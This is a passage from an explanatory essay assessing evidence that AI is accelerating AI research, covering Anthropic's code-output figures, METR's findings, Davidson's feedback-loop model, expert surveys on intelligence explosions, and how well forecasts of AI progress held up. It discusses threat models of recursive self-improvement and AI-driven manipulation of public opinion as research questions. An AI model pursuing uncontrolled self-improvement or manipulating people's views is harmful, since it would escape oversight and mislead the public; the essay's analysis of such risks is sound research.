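METR would not have been surprised if progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and that range implies a tenfold uncertainty about labour. Cotra's reasoning shows convincingly that if AI's help to researchers is the cause, labour must have sped up more than progress has, but it doesn't establish the figure of 10.

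Cotra noted that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered the polls very loose evidence because people voted with emoji on the company's messaging system. METR (2026) surveyed a wider range of technical workers, who reported at the median that AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

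### What eight times as much code implies

Records of code avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure.

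Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what it implies for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and AI multiplies their code output by *M* but helps with nothing else, in the simplest model their total output rises by a factor of *M*^β. If they spent half their time on code, an eightfold increase in code output would raise total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

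This result hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would shift toward other work and spend only 17% of their time on code, so they would need to write it 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. Their total output would rise by a factor of 2.75. If the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 3, researchers would spend 95% of their time on code and would need to write it only about 4 times as fast. Their total output would rise by a factor of 3.07.

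The result is more sensitive to the other inputs. If coding takes 30% of the time instead of half, the factor is 1.9. Kwa's rough figure from the early-2025 experiment is that AI needs 1.83 lines for every line a person would write. If that is right, eight times as much code is equivalent to about 4.4 times as much, and the factor falls to about 2.1. Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered with before, or write more because it has become fun. Kwa settled on a factor of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

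Kwa's figure is hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress. Under Cotra's first two assumptions, 2.5 times as much labour makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Some of the gap may arise because Kwa used figures from the spring, and Anthropic had better models by October. Kwa also left out AI's help with work other than coding. But one would also expect this gap if a good part of the acceleration had another cause, such as reinforcement learning.

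### Whether faster research would keep accelerating

AI can help speed up research without yet improving itself recursively. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic had therefore not reached the second stage of Bostrom's scenario, in which the system is better at AI design than its programmers.

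*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR's findings led Davidson to raise his estimate of the first link's strength a lot, the second's less, and the third's only a little.

Davidson's argument about the second link bears on the dispute over scarce compute. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could quite double research effort while compute stayed fixed. If extra labour has made software progress two or three times as fast, compute can't be such a severe constraint, though Davidson still thinks it could become one later.

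If AI didn't cause the acceleration, and the same research effort brought more progress because reinforcement learning was a rich source of gains, then the third link is the stronger one. Davidson argued that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate of at least one link. He called this moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion and thought it "could go either way".

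*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was. A year of benchmark scores is also too short to distinguish a self-reinforcing loop, which should make the line of scores curve upwards, from a single improvement in methods, which should give a new straight line.

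### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI speeds up research in general, public discoveries should also come faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR (2026) collected public records of discoveries and checked whether their rate changed around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so the result did not depend on companies' announcements.

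Human Progress's *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* quotes the three findings. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count, and the note predates part of that year's wave of AI proofs. Optimisations, such as rewriting an algorithm to run more efficiently, had not accelerated dramatically.

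Optimisation is the closest of the three to AI research, so the last finding is some evidence against a large effect. It is weak evidence about Anthropic, because an AI company has good reason to keep a better training method to itself, and Cunningham and Rush thought it quite plausible that companies were doing so. The sharp rise in discovered security flaws is hard to interpret as a measure of skill, because ten times as many people searching with the same tools would also find more flaws.

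### A speed measured on benchmarks

METR's doubling refers to the growth of benchmark scores. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messier work. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its finding that progress across the industry sped up with the first reasoning models in 2024. The best models are also nearing the upper limit of what the tests can measure, and Kinniment and colleagues mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of their November update.

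The assessment is therefore not direct evidence about strategy or persuasion. AECI could rise at 1.9 times its earlier rate whether models were improving at these skills twice as fast as before, at the old speed, or not at all. The few results from the period of acceleration are mixed. Models improved quickly at forecasting, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not clearly do better than Opus 5 in the simulated vending business.

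Researchers could measure how fast AI persuasion is improving in much the same way as METR did. They would have to repeat the same experiment with each new model, using the same issues, the same instructions and similar participants, and follow those people for several months. Two or three years of results would show whether the models' effect on people's views was growing, and whether that growth had sped up when research did.

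## What experts and forecasters expected

Nobody has yet measured how fast AI persuasion is improving or whether an AI can plan well over many years, but researchers can survey experts about what they expect. Most of these surveys focus on when AI will reach human level, and few cover self-improvement or influence over people.

While writing *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ran an early survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller. In the invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), they told the hundred most-cited AI researchers that the answers would show what the field thought only if nearly everybody replied. Later surveys have been much larger, but their response rates have not come close to that level.

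### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed people who had published at six leading venues, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. Most questions went to random subsets of respondents, so only about 300 people answered each question about an intelligence explosion.

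One subset judged an argument much like Good's. If AI does nearly all research and development, the argument runs, better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself. Within five years this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the 299 answers:

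| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

So 53% gave the argument about even odds or better, and 71% gave it about even odds or worse. Both figures include the people who chose about even odds, so each gives a very different impression when quoted alone.

Two other subsets had to assume that AI could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated the chance of a dramatic speedup in global technology, for example tenfold, or of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions".

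| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speedup within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speedup within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better at all professions within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The question about professions comes closest to Bostrom's superintelligence because it covers diplomats, salespeople and AI researchers. But the question defines "vastly better" as either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI no more persuasive than a good salesperson could qualify if it were vastly cheaper.

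These medians hardly moved between 2016 and 2023, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time. But the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 in the last year of that period. Researchers had seen AI improve faster than they expected, but nothing had yet happened that could test their views on what would follow human-level AI.

AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 79% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that people might consider a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. The answers also don't show that respondents expected AI to be especially skilled at persuasion, because a government could manipulate opinion by flooding social media with cheap, mediocre posts.

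The low response rate makes all these figures less certain. If 53% of the 15% who replied favoured some view, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 8% to 93%, though the extremes are very unlikely. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague about the subject, looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to matter much. Highly cited authors were less likely to reply, but those who did gave similar answers about the risk of extremely bad outcomes. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that critics have underestimated how robust the survey is.

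### Interviews about automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed (14%) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what that would look like and what risks it would bring.

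Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 had doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

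Participants' explanations for this split give reasons to distrust both sides. Company researchers have seen earlier objections fail, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, but one participant said anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

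The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't show what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. The counts also depend on how one reads the transcripts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use, but in the detailed results, only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this, and six gave mixed answers.

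Eighteen participants thought automated AI research would make other AI risks worse. One company researcher said that self-improvement "just feels like it improves all capabilities across the board", which is an intuitive version of Bostrom's argument from indirect reach. If this is right, strategy and persuasion would improve too, but the researcher gave no measurement of how much.

Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought having the ideas would be harder for AI. The 2026 experiments largely support this view, since models handled the engineering but failed to invent a competitive training method. However, one participant counted choosing experiments as part of research taste, and models have since outperformed experts at making that choice on small tasks.

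Another participant thought models might need five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. At the seven-month doubling time METR had reported, this would have taken almost three years, but models could do about a week's work after just over a year.

By September 2026, prominent people from universities and AI companies had jointly argued that an intelligence explosion is possible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as co-authors, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to GovAI, a research organisation that summarised the paper, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The names show that the possibility has serious support, but not how common the view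 is, because people co-write a paper when they agree with it. Tom Davidson, whose growth models support the same conclusion, is also a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for those models.

### A panel that asks for numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects predictions that can be checked later from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute designed the panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, to find out whether people expected AI to accelerate its own development.

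The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of measurable stand-ins for self-improvement, such as scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. It does not give a response rate. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on those problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, and expected junior hiring at technology companies to stay low.

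All of these numbers could change even if AI were not improving itself. A stock-market bubble would raise companies' value per employee, and a recession would reduce junior hiring. Correct predictions of these numbers therefore wouldn't show that the forecaster was right about self-improvement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's eighth wave, in 2026, mainly concerned AI progress in general rather than strategy or persuasion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* focuses on AI's effect on society by 2040, the arrival of human-level AI and what might block it, and METR's time horizon.

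### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about all occupations. The researchers forecast a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although the two events sound almost the same.

The format of the question mattered too. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away. For those who were given years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. Both effects are larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

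LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each one as the best match when the time came. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that someone certain of moderate progress might still expect 23% of the panel to choose rapid, and would answer 23% while believing the chance was zero. The institute corrected its report.

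The choice of respondents also affects the results. In the 2023 survey, 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have made researchers more worried, or those who were already worried may have chosen to think about it more.

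In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on another survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may have become more worried, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, which makes it hard to track opinion over time.

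### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

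| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median of AI researchers in a December 2024 survey: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Median LEAP expert: LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Most forecasters: METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
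| Todd: FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32%, and 97% for 2030. Those scores mean odds of about 0.47 to 1 and 32 to 1 that a model solves a problem. If the odds had grown at a steady rate between the two forecasts, models would have reached 94%, or about 16 to 1, in spring 2030. They reached it about three and a half years earlier.

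Todd gives two reasons for the error. He assumed a pace halfway between the slow progress before 2024 and the faster progress after it, but the faster pace continued. He also thought in percentage points, but steady progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% will later double it from 10% to 20%, not raise it to 12%.

Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in another survey was a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. The LEAP experts' error was also smaller than it looks. A commenter noted that the programming test had 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five, and several models had already solved three between them.

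Many forecasters were also overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident contained the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right.

Todd's ranking of the groups is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because most of the forecasts were too low for the same reason: the faster trend unexpectedly continued. People who always expect rapid progress will look like good forecasters whenever progress is rapid. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters might have ranked first and the company leaders last.

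Forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, but they were more accurate about the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasts about persuasion are harder to check than forecasts about FrontierMath scores, which come from a fixed set of problems, or a company's revenue, which appears in its accounts. Suppose someone had predicted in 2024 that AI would be better than human experts at persuasion by the end of 2026. AI beat champion debaters in typed conversations followed immediately by a survey, so the prediction was right by that measure. Linch would place AI below the median professional if persuasion includes building relationships and getting attention, and by that definition the prediction was wrong. Better data would not resolve the disagreement,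 because the forecaster never specified which kind of persuasion counted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting and persuasion is more specific than most, but they didn't define what counts as acting against one's own interest. Forecasts about strategy are even harder to score, because a long-term plan can take a decade to judge.

A good record of predicting benchmark results may not carry over to persuasion and strategy. Predicting FrontierMath scores requires knowing how quickly training improves performance on checkable tasks. Predicting AI's influence on voters also requires knowing how often people ignore messages, whom they trust and how soon they return to their earlier views. A political scientist may know more about this than the machine-learning researchers who answer most AI surveys. Alexander raises a similar doubt about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*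 (2026). These systems now match the best people on standard questions, but he writes that researchers still need to learn how the systems' success declines on less traditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

Survey designers could ask more precise questions, such as how far AI will lead champion debaters six months after a conversation if the 2026 experiment is repeated. But that question would measure only one part of social manipulation. A participant in Field and colleagues' interviews described the same dilemma for rules that would trigger a response to self-improving AI, saying that the more concrete the rule, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

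Researchers can also ask experts what a given result would imply. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how this would affect society. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion. A larger study could include similar questions about persuasion, such as how many votes an AI would change in a real election if it beat champion debaters by ten points in an experiment.
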